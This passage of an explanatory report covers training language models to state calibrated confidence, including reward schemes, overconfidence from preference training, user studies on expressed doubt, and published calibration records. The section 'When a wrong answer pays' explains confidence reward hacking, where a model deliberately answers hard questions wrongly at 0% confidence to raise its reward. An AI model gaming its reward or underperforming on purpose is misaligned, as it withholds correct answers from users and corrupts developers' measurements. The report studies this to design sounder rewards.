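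An ECE of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still poor, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the model sometimes gives high confidence to several answers that contradict each other. Someone who uses such a model outside the subjects it trained on should still expect overconfidence, though less of it.

### When a wrong answer pays

Combining the two goals in one reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and its reward is the negative Brier score alone. If it gives its best answer and states 30% confidence, its average reward is −0.21. If it writes gibberish and states 0% confidence, its reward is exactly zero, because the answer is certainly wrong and 0% is the correct confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement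 Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

Adding a point for right answers removes the problem only if the calibration term is not weighted too heavily. The table shows the average reward for answering as well as possible and reporting confidence honestly. Answering with gibberish and reporting 0% confidence earns zero in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | One point, minus the Brier score | One point, minus twice the Brier score |
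|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In the last column, gibberish scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%, so the model would benefit from answering the easy questions and writing gibberish for the hard ones.

Tan and colleagues prove that, to avoid this, a scheme must reward a right answer at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence a model can state. A right answer at confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). If the scheme is proper, an honest model's expected reward grows with its chance of being right at the rate f(c) − g(c). Higher confidence should never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one, so this difference is smallest at the lowest confidence, which is why the condition applies there.

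With a weight k on the Brier score, a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must not exceed 1, or the wrong answer would earn more. RLCR sets k to 1. The logarithmic score fails at any weight unless the developer also sets a minimum confidence, because its penalty for a right answer at 0% is infinite. Rewarding Doubt avoids the problem by adjusting the confidence only after the answer is fixed, so the model cannot increase its reward by giving a wrong answer.

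The researchers tested these predictions on several small models. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 (3B) answered correctly on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| One point, minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| One point, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
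| One point, plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the arithmetic predicts. But the same reward had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to nearly zero on another, so a developer who checked only the first set would have missed the problem. The condition identifies which schemes give a model an incentive to answer wrongly, but not whether the model will learn to do so in training.

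Some of the wrong answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Many users would prefer that to a guess with a 30% chance of being right, so not all of the lost accuracy was harmful, though the loss on easy questions is harder to justify.

A company could train an assistant with a proper reward and still get one that is somewhat overconfident. Tan and colleagues designed some proper rewards that penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. A model does best under all of them by reporting its honest confidence, but training may not reach that optimum exactly. Models trained with the first kind tended to end up more overconfident than models trained with the second.

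### Confidence that never moves

Reinforcement learning also works poorly when a model almost always outputs the same few confidence levels. It samples responses and makes the higher-reward ones more frequent, so it can't reward a confidence of 40% that the model never outputs.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. The researchers prove that calibration training can pull a model away from its dominant value only to the extent that the model sometimes states other values. The upper limit on this pull is a fifth as large for a model that states 95% confidence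 in 98 of every 100 responses as for one that states it in 90.

In their test of RLCR on Qwen3 (8B), the ECE fell during training, but the model got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. It had only shifted among the confidence values it used most until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

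Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, which gives a success rate q. Each response then gets a target confidence halfway between q and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. Those targets average 60%, so the model's average confidence on the question matches its success rate, while right responses get higher confidence than wrong ones.

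The method then uses equal numbers of examples for each target confidence value, so the model is trained on low and middling confidence as often as high. The model learns the confidence figure from all the examples, but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

Starting from this model instead of the original one lowered the average ECE for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With RLCR, it fell from 14.5 points to 8.6 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. CalibSFT is less convincing without reinforcement learning. It cut the ECE sharply, but outside mathematics it made the model slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

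### If preference training comes afterwards

A developer who has calibrated a model may still want to train it on people's preferences, and those people may still like confident answers. The earlier model of an audience that pays a bonus λ for confidence gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the developer keeps a Brier-type reward in the mix, with weight w. The model's best stated confidence, r, maximizes

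−w(r − p)² + λr

which gives r = p + λ/(2w), up to a maximum of 100%. If λ is 0.3, the model overstates its confidence by 15 percentage points when w is 1 and by 5 points when w is 3. If the developer drops the calibration reward altogether, w is zero and nothing in the reward stops the model from saying 100% every time. On this reasoning, calibration training should run alongside preference training or after it. Calibration training that comes first and then stops offers little protection, except that preference training may end before it has undone the earlier work.

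Nobody appears to have published a study that puts a model trained with something like RLCR through ordinary preference training and measures its confidence before and after. The nearest experiment is Sahoo's, which started from an ordinary Qwen3 (8B). The model gained a point for agreeing with a wrong answer that the researcher had planted in the question and lost a point for contradicting it. It also gained up to half a point for using words that sounded certain. On 1,000 exam questions, its ECE rose from 9.7 points to 10.3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

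That result is only mildly reassuring. The training was short, and the model was already resistant, correcting the planted error in two of three trial prompts before training began. Sahoo also measured token probabilities, although much of the reward depended on wording, so the model could have started to sound much more certain without changing the measurement.

### Will users accept doubt?

Models would be easier to keep calibrated if users liked calibrated answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice came with high, medium or low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when confidence was high on right answers or low on wrong ones, but by only 2 points when this was reversed.

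Participants also rated how useful each piece of advice was, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Advice | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 1.87 |
| Confidence fitted the answer | 2.21 |
| Confidence did not fit the answer | 2.09 |

People in the experiment rated the assistant higher when its confidence was well placed, but the difference in ratings between high and low confidence was five times as large. A developer who trained on such ratings would therefore raise them more by making the assistant sound sure than by making its confidence accurate, even though accurate confidence helped people solve the puzzles. The experiment exaggerates what calibration could achieve, because it counted any right answer with low confidence as a mismatch, while even a calibrated model gets three in ten right among answers given with 30% confidence.

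Expressing doubt also had mixed effects in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often. But they got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers.

These benefits depend on the doubt being attached to wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added doubt to exactly the AI contributions they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right ones barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the doubt went, 13 of the 42 warnings fell on right contributions. Acceptance of the wrong ones that it flagged fell from 57% to 41%, and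 acceptance of right contributions fell by about as much. Neither change was statistically significant, so it is unclear how much these warnings helped or harmed. But the results suggest that a developer should improve a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones before making it express more doubt.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no sign that a model gains credibility for its other answers by admitting ignorance on some questions. Participants thought the AI sounded more confident when it made up an answer than when it refused, but they did not infer that an AI that sometimes refused was surer of the rest. The company therefore loses goodwill with each refusal, and regains none through the other answers unless users can see that those answers are more often right.

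### Publishing the record

Users can see that only if someone publishes how the forecasts compare with outcomes. Weather agencies routinely do this. The US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts of storms' paths and strength with what happened and publishes the results after each season. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts posts verification scores on its website. A forecaster at such an agency who skewed forecasts to please the public would damage a record that colleagues and rivals can inspect.

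The Weather Channel's wet bias became known only because two outsiders saved its forecasts every morning for more than a year. Outsiders such as ForecastWatch now regularly check commercial forecasts, but a company can still choose whether to publish its own errors.

In reporting calibration, AI developers are closer to the Weather Channel of 2004 than to the Hurricane Center. OpenAI published reliability diagrams for GPT-4 in 2023, but later releases did not include them, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. They blame habit more than difficulty, since a developer would only need to record the model's confidence and add a column to the results. They also want paper reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as seriously as missing training details.

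Outside evaluators provide some of the missing data. Scale Labs reports models' calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, and ConfidenceBench reports Brier scores. Users can compare models with these scores, but can't use them to correct a model's stated confidence on everyday questions, because the test questions are too different.

A more useful publication would look like a weather agency's record. For every release, the developer or an outside body would list how often the model stated each level of confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, separately for a few common uses such as medicine and law. Users need those counts to adjust the model's stated confidence for easier or harder questions. Someone would have to pay for new questions each time and for people to check the grading.

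The headline score also needs to be chosen carefully, because publishing it gives developers a new target. A company competing on ECE alone could top the table with a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, like the forecaster who gives the base rate every day. Publishing a Brier score as well would expose this.
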